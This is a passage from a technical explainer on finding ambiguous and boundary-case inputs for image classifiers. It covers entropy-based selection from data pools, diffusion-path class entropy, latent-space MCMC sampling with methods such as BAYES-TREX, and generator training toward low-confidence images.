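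Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z, the constant that makes the density integrate to one, and leaves the usual softmax. Adding 5 to every logit of one image leaves its class posterior unchanged and multiplies its density by e⁵, or about 148. Ordinary training doesn't determine this shared offset, but the joint model learns it by maximizing log p(x) along with log p(y|x).

The posterior entropy of a joint model is therefore its softmax entropy, and there is no second posterior to compare it with. The joint model adds a density, and training it can also improve the class probabilities. On photographs in 100 classes, Grathwohl and colleagues measured 72.2% accuracy and nearly perfect calibration for the joint model, while the same network trained normally had 74.2% accuracy and was badly overconfident. Learning the density requires drawing samples from the model throughout training, which is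 slow and can be unstable.

The joint model's density was only moderately reliable at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. It scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A flow model scored 0.05, meaning it nearly always gave the house numbers the higher density even though it was trained on CIFAR-10.

More recent comparisons do not strongly support combining classification and generation in one model. In the ImageNet tests by Sudakov and colleagues, a recent joint model reached 76.4%, below their own classifier. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of joint model with pairs of separate models on 29 datasets. A joint model was often close to the best pair but rarely better, and the energy-based joint models classified competitively but generated less realistic records. Separate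 models are also more practical for probing an existing classifier, because a joint model would need its own training and have its own posterior.

### Class entropy along the denoising path

Adding noise to an image hides fine detail first, and with enough noise even a saturated posterior becomes uncertain. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, the entropy averages 0.004 nats over all inputs. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.83, the classes overlap as much as they do with m = 1, and the average rises to 0.36 nats. With still more noise, it approaches 0.69 nats. A diffusion model goes through these stages in reverse, from an image that could belong to either class to one that clearly belongs to one.

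The conditional entropy of the class, H(Y|X_t), is the posterior entropy averaged over images X_t at noise level t. Its rate of change shows when the class is being decided. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) shows that two classes contribute to this rate only while both remain plausible and their denoising directions still differ. The entropy therefore changes fastest at intermediate noise levels, since the wrong class has almost no probability when there is too little noise, and the two directions are nearly the same when there is too much.

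Trained models do not provide the posterior at each noise level, so it has to be built up along the path. Handke, Koulischer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, used the update

log p(y|x_t) = log p(y|x_{t+1}) − [‖x_t − μ(x_{t+1}, y)‖² − ‖x_t − μ(x_{t+1})‖²] / 2σ_t²

Here μ is the model's prediction of the next, less noisy image, with or without the class label, and σ_t is the size of the random part of the step. If the prediction with the label is closer than the one without it to the image the sampler produced, the probability of that class goes up. The calculation starts from even odds, repeats the update at every step and averages the entropies over many generated images. Unlike the simple diffusion classifier, it keeps the weights in each step's likelihood.

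Comparing one class with all the others requires two more approximations. First, the model without a label stands in for "all the others", although it also covers the class in question. Second, the 2026 version gives the two sides equal prior probabilities. If the priors instead matched the frequencies of 1,000 equally common classes, the entropy of "this class or not" would average at most 0.008 nats, which would be hard to measure. With equal priors, the curve measures how separable the two sides are, not the uncertainty one would have about a random ImageNet picture.

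In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, the choice between dissimilar classes, such as deer and car, came earlier in generation, at higher noise, than the choice between more similar ones. Most of the change happened at intermediate noise levels. The 2026 paper found the same for most ImageNet classes, but "tiger shark" emerged at higher noise levels than usual and "paintbrush" at much lower ones. With Stable Diffusion, the researchers compared the prompt "a wooden chair" with versions that added a detail. The two prompts separated early when the detail was blue walls or a black-and-white style, and later when it was a cat or a window.

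These curves describe the generator's classes, not the probed classifier's uncertainty. They are also averages over generated images, so they cannot show whether a particular photograph is ambiguous. Handke and colleagues add that systematic errors in the model's predictions can bias the updates, especially for unfamiliar inputs, and that changing a prompt may alter more of the image than intended. The curves are more useful for deciding when to intervene in generation. Once the class entropy has collapsed, guidance mostly changes details within the class, so entropy guidance must act earlier to produce an image between two classes.

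## How are low-confidence examples selected from existing data?

The simplest way to find low-confidence examples is to search a pool of inputs that already exist, such as a test set or a log of images that users have submitted. The pool needs no labels, because posterior entropy depends only on the classifier's output. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the probed classifier on every input in the pool and calculate the posterior entropy (or the margin, to study the border between two classes).
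2. Weight each score by an estimate of the density at that input, so that oddities move down the list.
3. Go down the list from the top, skipping any input that closely resembles one already chosen.
4. Inspect the first few dozen that remain.

Selecting low-confidence examples comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label for its training. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called it uncertainty sampling. They had 319,463 titles of news stories and wanted to recognize a topic without labeling them all. They first trained a classifier on three titles known to be on the topic. Then they looked up the labels of the four titles whose probability of being on the topic was closest to 0.5, and retrained the classifier with them. They did this 249 times. For most topics, the resulting 999 labels worked as well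 as 100,000 or more random ones, and in some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many. The gap was this large partly because each topic covered less than 0.5% of the titles, so random samples contained few examples of it.

Software testers use the same ranking for a different purpose. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) ranks unlabeled tests so that people first label those the classifier is likely to get wrong.

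Someone probing a finished classifier doesn't retrain it, so one pass through the pool is enough. But retraining also helps avoid repeats, because after people label one of ten near-identical images, retraining usually raises the classifier's confidence on the other nine. Without retraining, its confidence stays low on all ten, so they all remain at the top of the list.

### Mislabeled items

A wrong label can raise an example's entropy if the classifier trained on it, because the classifier may split its probability between that label and the one it learned from similar images. Images that are hard for classifiers may also be hard for people to label correctly. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) lists a small or negative margin, measured from the assigned label, among the common signs of a wrong label.

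A warning sign does not prove that a label is wrong, and George and colleagues explain why label errors are hard to confirm. Where data are plentiful and nearly all of one class, an example with another label is probably mislabeled. Where two classes are evenly mixed, the data alone cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones. Where data are scarce, a wrong label looks much like a rare but valid example. The examples at the top of an entropy ranking come mostly from the mixed and scarce regions, so automatic filtering is likely to delete valid rare cases along with the errors. Having a person check the labels of the top few dozen examples is safer. If an image was not in the training data, a wrong label does not affect the classifier's uncertainty about it, but it can make a correct prediction look like a mistake.

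### Outliers

The classifier may be unsure about an outlier only because it has seen nothing similar. A common remedy is to rank by

score(x) = H(x) × d(x)^β

where d(x) is the average similarity of x to the rest of the pool, and β sets how much this matters. Too large a β defeats the purpose. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, using the density itself as d(x), β = 1 keeps the tie at x = 0 at the top of the list. With β = 3 the highest score moves to about x = ±1.2, where the classifier is 99.9% certain. Requiring a small margin before applying the weights prevents this.

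Density weighting also makes the selected examples less varied. In a study of text summarization, *DUAL* (2025) found that a density-based method consistently picked the fewest outliers, but its selections were less diverse. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) therefore uses density only to narrow the pool and makes the final choice another way.

Density weighting may not remove outliers that come in groups. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active learning methods, including entropy, on questions about pictures, and found them little or no better than random selection. The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as ones that required reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts. These made up 25–30% of the pool, and few were labeling errors. When the researchers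 removed half the pool, mostly questions of this kind, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random selection. However, they could identify these questions only after training on the whole labeled pool. In 2023, *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* also reported poor results for active learning on a language task and examined the same kind of outlier. Such groups may be worth keeping for probing, because a cluster of questions about written words suggests that the classifier cannot read, which is more useful to know than that it has low confidence on one strange picture.

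Someone looking for mistakes rather than the decision boundary may even want to rank outliers first. *FAST* (2024) points out that entropy finds errors near the boundary but misses confident errors far from it. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second score to catch these. Its method, DuFP, estimates a density for each class from the distances to nearby training examples, and uses Bayes' rule to compare the predicted class with the most likely alternative. It then raises the score of inputs that have a low density within the predicted class.

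In 18 tests on images and text, DuFP had an average rank of 1.2, compared with 5.8 for plain entropy. A random ordering of the examples scores about 50, and orderings that put the classifier's errors earlier score higher. On clean encyclopedia entries, DuFP scored 95.6 and entropy 90.6. On pictures of house numbers, half of them altered to fool the classifier, DuFP scored 65.8 and entropy 50.3, which is no better than a random ordering. Still, none of the other 21 methods tested had a better average rank than entropy. DuFP needs the training data and the classifier's internal features, so it cannot be applied directly to a classifier that only returns probabilities.

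### Repeats

*BatchBALD* (2019) shows that near-duplicates can make selecting examples by classifier disagreement worse than choosing at random. The experiment tripled the MNIST training set by adding slightly noisy copies of every digit, then selected the digits on which several versions of a classifier disagreed most. Scoring whole batches together solved the problem, because a copy adds nothing to the batch's score, but it was slow. According to *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023), choosing five images took one minute and choosing ten took 30 minutes. An approximation cut the time for ten images to two minutes, but it works poorly for larger batches.

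A faster option is to draw examples at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) found that this did about as well as joint scoring on a similar set of repeated digits, and took no longer than picking the top-scoring examples. It also works with a single hidden classifier, whereas joint scoring needs several versions of the classifier to compare.

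Another approach, which *Cover First, Disagree Softly* (2026) applies to audio, scores each example only by the neighbors that earlier picks don't already represent. Once the list contains one image from a tight cluster, the others add little. An isolated example adds at most its own weight, so the rule limits both repeats and outliers without penalizing sparse regions.

All rules of this kind need a measure of similarity. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) recommends comparing the classifier's predicted probabilities rather than the input features. This is a poor choice for probing because the rule would treat all images given a 50% probability of being a 1 and 50% of being a 7 as copies. Distances between image features, for example from an autoencoder, avoid this problem. Removing repeats also hides how common each kind of uncertain case is, so it helps to record how many similar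 images each chosen one represents.

### Generating an example, then finding its real neighbor

*Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (Zhu and Bento, 2017) trained a GAN on an unlabeled pool, then adjusted its latent codes by gradient descent until the generated images lay near the boundary of a two-class classifier. People then labeled these images for training. When the classifier was trained on 5s and 7s from MNIST and tested on digits from a different collection, 350 training examples gave better accuracy than the 70.4% reached with all 11,000 real ones. But when the test digits also came from MNIST, accuracy started to fall after about 100 examples. Zhu and Bento suspect that the generator kept producing similar images. They also had to abandon an experiment with cats and dogs because people could not confidently identify most of the generated animals.

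Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, keep the generator but have people label real images instead. Their method, ASAL, works as follows:

1. Train a GAN on the pool, and store 50 numbers describing each real image, taken for example from an autoencoder.
2. Start from random latent codes and take 100 gradient steps that raise the classifier's entropy.
3. Find the real image whose stored description is closest to that of each generated image.
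4. Have people label the real images, retrain the classifier and repeat from step 2.

The stored descriptions form a search tree, so finding a neighbor doesn't require comparing every image. Choosing ten images from 16 million took about 44 seconds, compared with 53 minutes to score the whole pool by entropy. Including the time to read the files, selecting from nearly 10 million scenes took 471 seconds, compared with 3,660 seconds for entropy scoring.

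These times exclude ASAL's preparation, which takes about 28 hours for 16 million images, mostly to train the GAN. ASAL would take less total time than the full scan only after about 32 rounds. Probing one fixed classifier takes a single round, so the full scan is much faster. ASAL makes more sense for probing many classifiers with the same pool. It also needs the classifier's gradients, or a substitute for them, while a scan needs only the classifier's probabilities.

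ASAL beat random selection on eight of ten benchmarks. On 5s and 7s, it reached 98.5% accuracy with 200 labels, while random selection needed 500. The digits it retrieved had 63% higher entropy than random ones. Mayer and Timofte also reran the 2017 method with a better GAN. That method did well on digits until about 350 labels, when the generated images became too hard to label reliably. On cars and horses, it was clearly worse than random selection. These results support labeling real neighbors rather than generated images, at least with the GANs of that time. Maryam and colleagues have since found that diffusion models produce more valid images of complex subjects.

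ASAL's two failures show that the real image closest to a generated one can be misleading. When the task was to find people wearing glasses, ASAL sometimes generated a face with glasses that the classifier was unsure about, but retrieved a similar face without them, because the stored description covered many features besides glasses. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, ASAL did no better than random selection, although scanning the whole pool for high-entropy images did. Changing the description hardly helped, so Mayer and Timofte blame the small pool of 50,000 images, saying that either the GAN learned unrealistic features or the pool had no close matches. Running the probed classifier on each retrieved image takes little time and shows whether its confidence is low on that image too.

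### Choosing among synthetic candidates

The same selection problem arises with synthetic images, since a generator can produce far more candidates than anyone can use. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, choose from such a pool to improve a classifier's training. For each candidate they calculate

r = exp(−Δ²/2τ²) × H × b

where Δ is the margin, τ sets how wide a band around the boundary counts, H is the entropy, and b runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the candidate resembles real data. The score is then

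G = max(0, √(r/λ) − n·p)

where n is the number of real training examples, p is their density near the candidate, and λ sets the overall amount of synthetic data. Density counts against a candidate here, because a well-covered part of the boundary has less need of new examples, and b takes over the job of excluding unrealistic ones. The method then picks candidates that represent many other high-scoring ones, and stops when the next pick would add little.

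The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. "Two moons" is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, and the researchers deliberately left out training points near the boundary.

| Added to the real training data | Two moons | Digits 3 and 8 | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.6% | 93.9% | 80.4% |
| Random candidates | 93.0% | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| Most uncertain candidates | 94.3% | 93.9% | 80.8% |
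| LiBaGS selection | 94.5% | 95.4% | 81.6% |

LiBaGS had the highest average on all three tasks, but by small margins. On cats and dogs, it beat random candidates by 0.4 percentage points, while its own results had a standard deviation of 1.7 across runs. Much of the benefit seems to come from adding any candidates. Choosing purely by uncertainty did worse than choosing at random on both image tasks, which fits the concern that a raw uncertainty ranking selects too many poor examples. These results are about training, and a candidate that improves a classifier may not help a person understand it.

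### When is selection enough?

Selecting existing examples is better than generating new ones when the pool is large and resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Because the selected examples are real inputs, their ambiguity can't be an artifact of the generator. Scanning the pool also takes little enough compute to try before training a generator.

However, the pool may contain nothing near the part of the boundary that matters. The 12 ties and near-ties that Booth and colleagues found among 10,000 test digits can cover at most 12 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. At that rate, finding 100 examples would take about 83,000 images, and there might still be no examples between 1 and 7. Generation is more useful for a rare pair of classes, or for seeing how examples vary along one stretch of the boundary.

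ASAL's retrieval step can also help with this decision. If synthetic images tied between two classes have close real neighbors that the classifier is also unsure about, selecting from the pool is probably enough. If the nearest real images are distant or the classifier is confident about them, either the pool has a gap or the generated images are unrealistic, and a person has to look at the images to tell which.

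## How can a generator's latent space be sampled for a chosen confidence?

Ties between classes are as rare among random images from a generator as they are in a pool of real ones, so Booth and colleagues search for images deliberately. Their method, BAYES-TREX, moves through the generator's latent space in random steps that favor codes whose images get the chosen probabilities from the classifier. This produces a sample of such images, with the more plausible ones appearing more often.

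### Why an exact level set is hard to sample

The target is the distribution from the first section, where f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities and **p** is the chosen list:

p(x | f(x) = **p**) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = **p** | x)

The second factor is zero for every image outside the level set.

The usual way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Its simplest form, random-walk Metropolis, has four steps:

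1. Start from any input.
2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. Divide the target density at the new input by the density at the current one. Move if the ratio is 1 or more, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current input, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

In the long run, the chain of recorded inputs visits each region in proportion to its probability under the target distribution. The unknown constant cancels in step 3.

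This procedure fails on an exact level set. Like a line drawn on a sheet of paper, the set has no area, so a random starting point almost certainly misses it. The densities at the current and proposed inputs are then both zero, and their ratio is undefined. A chain that started on the level set would reject almost every move, because a random step leads off it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the gradient of the log-density to make longer and better-aimed moves, does not help, because the density is flat at zero everywhere off the level set. With three or more classes, a tie at exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0, …) does not exist, because a softmax never returns exactly zero.

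### Widening the level set

The remedy is to accept images that come close. Booth and colleagues introduce an imaginary noisy reading of each class probability, uᵢ, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x)ᵢ and standard deviation σ. They then look for images whose noisy readings equal the target. Nobody adds noise to the classifier; it only changes the formula. Substituting the Gaussian density gives

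log p(x | **u** = **p**) = log p(x) − Σ (f(x)ᵢ − pᵢ)² / 2σ² + constant

Each image now receives a penalty for missing the target. With two classes, a target of (0.5, 0.5) and σ = 0.05, the penalty is 1 nat for a prediction of (0.55, 0.45), 4 nats for (0.6, 0.4) and 100 nats for (1, 0). If two images are equally plausible, the chain moves from the one predicted at (0.55, 0.45) to the one at (0.6, 0.4) with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. A smaller σ keeps the samples closer to the level set, and a very large σ gives ordinary samples from p(x).

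The penalty also gives HMC a useful gradient, but mainly near the boundary. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, the classifier is so confident at x = 2 that its output barely changes with x. There, the penalty's gradient toward the boundary is 0.015, while the density's gradient toward the center of class B is 1. A chain that starts among confident inputs may therefore wander for some time before reaching the boundary.

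Widening the level set also affects how the samples spread along it. *Asymptotically exact inference in differentiable generative models* (Graham and Storkey, 2016) derives the distribution that remains as the tolerance shrinks to zero. It contains the density and a second factor, which is larger where the output changes slowly, because a fixed tolerance in probability covers a wider strip of inputs there. If two places have the same density but the classifier's confidence changes twice as fast in one, that place gets half as many samples. The number of samples from a stretch of boundary therefore indicates how common near-ties are there, but is a poor measure of the stretch's length.

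### Sampling codes instead of pixels

The relaxed formula still requires p(x) and a chain that moves through 784 pixel values. Booth and colleagues avoid both by sampling the code z, from which the generator g builds the image:

p(z | **u** = **p**) ∝ p(z) · exp(−Σ (f(g(z))ᵢ − pᵢ)² / 2σ²)

To see why this gives the right images, suppose we draw codes from p(z), decode each one, and keep it with probability equal to the exponential factor. The decoded images follow the generator's distribution, p(x), so the ones we keep follow p(x) times the factor, which is the relaxed target. Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* and note that the generator need not be invertible or smooth. The method doesn't require the density of an image, so it works with a GAN as well as a VAE. For both, p(z) is normally a standard Gaussian, which is easy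 to evaluate.

Random-walk Metropolis needs only the classifier's probabilities. HMC also needs gradients through the classifier and the generator, so it cannot be used with a classifier that one can only query.

### Two conditions for a tie

The full penalty has one term per class, which becomes unwieldy with many classes. For a tie between classes i and j, Booth and colleagues use just two conditions, each with its own Gaussian penalty:

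- |f(x)ᵢ − f(x)ⱼ| should be 0
- min(f(x)ᵢ, f(x)ⱼ) − (the highest probability of any other class) should be 0.5

The first condition alone would allow (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), where the two classes are equally likely but a third is almost certain. The second condition rules this out because two equal probabilities cannot exceed 0.5 each, so the difference reaches 0.5 only if the two classes share all the probability. An even three-way split meets the first condition exactly but incurs a penalty of 50 nats under the second when σ = 0.05.

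Other targets need only one condition. For a confident prediction, the probability of the chosen class should be 1. For an image that is equally ambiguous among all ten digits, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities should be 0.

### A fixed target or a reward for entropy?

One could also sample codes in proportion to

p(z) · exp(β H(f(g(z))))

where β sets how strongly the sampler favors high entropy. This is only an illustration, and Booth and colleagues did not test it. It has the advantage that nobody has to name a pair of classes in advance.

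β is difficult to choose. In the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, weighting by entropy raises the share of inputs with a top probability below 0.9 from 0.4% to 6% with β = 5, 57% with β = 10 and 99.8% with β = 20. The right value depends on how well the classes separate, so a β that suits the digits 4 and 9 may produce almost no ties between 0 and 7.

With ten classes, a large β also favors images that don't resemble any particular class. With β = 10, an even ten-way split gets nearly ten million times as much weight as a two-way tie. When Booth and colleagues sampled ten-way ties directly, the images were very blurry and not very realistic. Entropy weighting with a moderate β could help with a first survey of where a classifier is unsure, but a fixed target is better for studying one border between classes.

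### The 2020 forerunner

Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, had already sampled latent codes using a Dirichlet relaxation instead of a Gaussian one. A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of probabilities that sum to one. Raising its parameter α makes the relaxation stricter, as lowering σ does for the Gaussian. They used only random-walk proposals, without gradients.

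The first test used artificial pictures of triangles on top of rectangles. Wide rectangles with short triangles counted as houses, and narrow rectangles with tall triangles counted as rockets. The true distribution of shapes was known, so the test didn't need a learned generator, which could have distorted the results. For a target of 50% confidence in each class, with α = 10, the average confidence was 51.0%. Some of the ambiguous pictures were blends of the two classes, with proportions between those of a house and a rocket, but others were extreme cases, such as very low rectangles.

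The 2020 experiments on MNIST used a VAE and a GAN with five-dimensional latent codes. For samples between 1 and 7, the target confidence was 0.46 for each of those two digits and 0.01 for every other digit. Most of the VAE samples had a short but visible horizontal stroke. The GAN produced sharper images, but fewer than ten distinct ones for each target.

### How closely did the samples match their targets?

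The 2021 experiments added Fashion-MNIST, which has small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and CLEVR, which has computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. For CLEVR, the code is a list of objects with their positions, colors and other properties, and a drawing program replaces the learned generator.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | VAE or GAN | VAE or GAN | Drawing program |
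| Sampler | HMC | HMC | Random-walk Metropolis |
| Samples per run | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Time per step | 1.18 s | 1.96 s | 3.75 s |

All the experiments used σ = 0.05. On a single graphics card released in 2016, a run took about 39 minutes for digits, 65 for clothing and 31 for scenes. Covering all 45 pairs of digits would take about 30 hours.

Most samples came close to their targets. The table gives the average probability and its standard deviation.

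| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 at 0.5 each | 0.49 ± 0.02 and 0.49 ± 0.03 |
| T-shirt and dress at 0.5 each | 0.48 ± 0.02 and 0.48 ± 0.02 |
| Digit 8 at 0.4, digit 9 at 0.6 | 0.38 ± 0.04 and 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| Digit 8 at 0.1, digit 9 at 0.9 | 0.03 ± 0.04 and 0.94 ± 0.05 |
| Digit 4 at 1 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Two blue spheres at 1 | 0.89 ± 0.25 |

When the target probability for digit 8 was 0.1, the samples averaged only 0.03. Missing both target probabilities by 0.1 carries a penalty of 4 nats, which makes an image about 55 times less likely to be sampled. But images that are almost certainly a 9 are probably far more common than doubtful ones, so their number can outweigh the penalty. A smaller σ would reduce this bias. For the blue spheres, the wide spread suggests that some samples were far from the target.

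Sampling at several confidence levels can also show how images change between two classes. As the images moved from 8 to 9, the lower loop usually shrank to a stroke. Most images between T-shirts and trousers had both short sleeves and two separate legs, and the legs appeared even when the probability of trousers was 0.1. This suggests that the classifier relies on legs to recognize trousers. However, these images came from a VAE, which blends classes in its own way, so removing the legs from real pictures would be a useful check.

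### Comparison with the test set

Booth and colleagues found 12 ties and near-ties in the MNIST test set, meaning images with two class probabilities between 40% and 60%. These covered 10 pairs of digits. They found 162 among the 10,000 Fashion-MNIST test images, covering only 12 pairs of clothing classes. When they sampled the generator's latent space instead, they found ties for 38 of the 45 digit pairs and 28 of the 45 clothing pairs.

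This is good evidence that sampling reaches borders that a test set misses, especially for clothing, where the many test examples were concentrated in a few pairs. But the comparison is unequal, because 45 runs of 2,000 samples produce 90,000 images, nine times the size of a test set, and take far longer than a single pass through it. Ties may also be easier to find among the VAE's blurry images than among real ones. Decoding 90,000 random codes from the same VAE would be a better baseline, because it would separate the benefit of the search from that of having a generator.

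Sampling found no ties for the remaining pairs, including 0 and 7. The VAE may make no such images, or the chain may not have reached them, and we cannot tell which from a failed run alone.

### Why were ties rare with a GAN?

All the ties in that comparison came from a VAE. Sampling rarely succeeded with a GAN, and Booth and colleagues considered two explanations. The GAN's latent space might be hard for the sampler to explore, or the classifier might rarely have low confidence on sharp, realistic images.

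To decide between the two explanations, they trained a second classifier to be ambiguous, splitting its probability equally between the digit in an image and the next digit. An image of a 0, for example, was labeled half 0 and half 1, and a 9 was labeled half 9 and half 0. They then sampled from the same GAN and found ties for all ten pairs. They concluded that the second explanation was correct.

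The control shows that the software works with a GAN and that the chain can reach each kind of digit. However, it makes the search much easier. Every clear 0 is now a tie between 0 and 1, so if the GAN makes all ten digits equally often, about one random code in ten is a solution. For an ordinary classifier, the solutions may form a thin strip that covers less than a thousandth of the latent space. A sampler could easily find the larger target and miss the thin strip, so the first explanation remains possible. Because the codes have only five numbers, a more direct test is to decode a million random codes and count the ties.

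Even if ties are truly rare, the classifier isn't necessarily overconfident, because high confidence is appropriate for a clear digit. When classes are well separated, as in the two-Gaussian example with m = 3, even a perfect classifier produces very few near-ties. A GAN may also make fewer ambiguous digits than people do, because of mode collapse or because its discriminator rejects odd shapes. The 2020 paper attributed the shortage of GAN samples to overconfidence, but showing this would require human labels for the images, to compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy.

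The argument is stronger for CLEVR, where sampling found no ties although the classifier was only about 60% accurate. A classifier that is wrong so often should have many doubtful predictions. Still, the chain ran for only 500 steps and may have missed them.

### Confident mistakes

The same method can find confident errors. Booth and colleagues trained a generator on every class except one, then sampled images that the classifier confidently assigned to the missing class. If the generator never makes that class, every such image is a mistake. The classifier misclassified some thin 8s as 1s, certain styles of 6 and 9 as 4s, and chunky shoes as bags. For CLEVR, sampling generated images without two cylinders that were confidently classified as having two, though the test set contained no such errors. Sampling was not very reliable for that target, with an average confidence of only 0.55. A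 search for images misclassified as trousers failed.

Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on MNIST digits. One, ADDA, had also trained on unlabeled MNIST images, which raised its accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%. They then sampled images on which each classifier was highly confident and labeled ten per predicted digit by hand. On these, ADDA was right 72% of the time and the simpler classifier 80%, which they took as a sign that ADDA was more overconfident.

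That conclusion depends heavily on one digit. All ten images that ADDA confidently called a 1 were 0s. Without the images that each classifier called a 1, ADDA scores 80% and the simpler classifier scores 82%, a negligible difference with 90 images each. The samples therefore exposed a specific and serious fault in ADDA, but they are weak evidence that it is overconfident in general.

### Choosing the tolerance

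A fixed σ can be lenient for one pair of classes and very strict for another. In *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to robot controllers, where the target is a behavior such as a jerky movement. They chose σ automatically. The user sets a share of ordinary cases, such as 1%, and σ grows until that share falls within √3σ of the target. The factor is √3 because a uniform distribution with half-width √3σ has a standard deviation of σ.

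In the two-Gaussian example with σ = 0.05, the range around a tie contains about 8.5% of inputs when m = 1 but 0.05% when m = 3. If this rule requires 1% when m = 3, σ rises to about 0.28, and inputs with a top probability of 0.98 count as matches. The rule makes the samples more representative of ordinary cases, but they may no longer be ties. For boundary cases, it seems better to choose σ based on the acceptable error in confidence and use the share of inputs in the range only to judge how hard the search will be.

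A smaller σ also slows the sampler. *Manifold lifting* (Au, Graham and Thiery, 2020) shows that the steps have to shrink in proportion to σ, because longer ones leave the narrow strip and are rejected. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is then proportional to 1/σ² for a random walk and 1/σ for HMC. Reducing σ from 0.05 to 0.01 would take about 25 times as many steps with a random walk and five times as many with HMC.

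Constrained HMC avoids this slowdown. Graham and Storkey's version takes a step, then solves equations that bring the chain back onto the level set, so it needs no tolerance beyond rounding error. They tested it by filling in missing parts of digit images, using a VAE with 50-dimensional latent codes, ten times as many dimensions as in BAYES-TREX. The results looked similar to ordinary HMC's, but each sample took about 40 times as long. To sample a tie between two classes, the target would have to be one that a softmax can reach, such as 0.49 for each class. The method also needs the classifier's gradients.

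### Larger latent spaces

Booth and colleagues say their method is limited to low-dimensional latent spaces. Their learned generators used only five latent dimensions, while modern image generators use hundreds or thousands. Venkatraman and colleagues replace the chain with a diffusion model trained to produce suitable codes. Training requires only the value of the target density at each code, not gradients from the classifier or the generator.

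In a test on a face generator with codes of 512 numbers, a trained sampler matched a text description better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did. The scoring model gave ordinary faces an average of −1.52, compared with −0.62 for HMC and 1.23 for the trained sampler. HMC sometimes got stuck among poor matches, while the trained sampler's faces were somewhat less varied.

A test with CIFAR-10 is closer to probing a classifier, since it aimed to produce images that a classifier assigns to a given class. With a generator whose codes have 3,072 numbers, the average log-probability of the class was −5.88 for random images, −2.80 for HMC and −3.35 for the trained sampler. HMC matched the class slightly better, but the trained sampler's images were more realistic. An average of −3.35 corresponds to a typical probability of 3.5%, although a few images with very low probabilities can pull the average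 down. Producing images that the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes requires more precision than this, and Venkatraman and colleagues did not test it.

*Adaptive Destruction Processes for Diffusion Samplers* (2025) extends the approach by training samplers that need only five steps per code for the same kind of face generator, and *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) extends it to generators whose codes are sequences of symbols. *Posterior sampling via Langevin dynamics based on generative priors* (2024) keeps a gradient-guided random walk but runs it in the noise space of a fast pretrained generator. These methods make it more practical to sample larger latent spaces, but it is still unknown whether they can find narrow decision boundaries.

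### When to stop, and what the chain may have missed

Booth and colleagues chose the number of samples based on the results and the amount of computation required. Better stopping rules exist, but they need either a trusted sampler for comparison or a distribution with a simple shape, and neither was available. Starting several chains from different codes is a sensible check. If the chains return different kinds of images, the runs were too short, although agreement does not prove that they were long enough.

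It is also unknown how much of a level set the samples cover. Ties between 4 and 9 might include both 4s with a nearly closed top and badly drawn 9s, and a chain could sample one group and never reach the other. Booth and colleagues warn that finding no bad examples does not mean there are none.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, address the related problem of estimating how many inputs produce each output value. Their sampler counts its visits to each range of outputs and favors the ranges it has visited least, so it does not stay among the common ones. For a classifier of 5 by 5 black-and-white images, the estimate almost exactly matched a count of all 33.6 million possible inputs.

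They sampled pixels rather than codes, and for full-size images of 0s and 1s they saw no recognizable digit among hundreds of samples. Running the same kind of sampler on latent codes, weighted by p(z), could estimate what share of a generator's images are ties. This would help show whether a GAN makes few ambiguous digits or the chain fails to find them, but the estimated share could be correct even if the samples missed a group of ties.

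## How can a generator be trained or searched for boundary cases?

A Markov chain can search a fixed generator for the few latent codes that produce a tie between classes. One can also train the generator until a large share of its images are near-ties, or use an optimizer to search for one boundary image at a time. A long enough chain guarantees that more plausible images appear more often, but the other two methods do not. However, a trained generator makes each new case in a single pass, and some optimizer searches need only the classifier's predictions.

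### Training a GAN against the classifier

Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *GASTeN*, adapt a GAN to make realistic images on which a given two-class classifier has low confidence. The GAN first learns from ordinary images of the two classes. Training then continues with an extra term in the generator's loss:

L = L_GAN + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|

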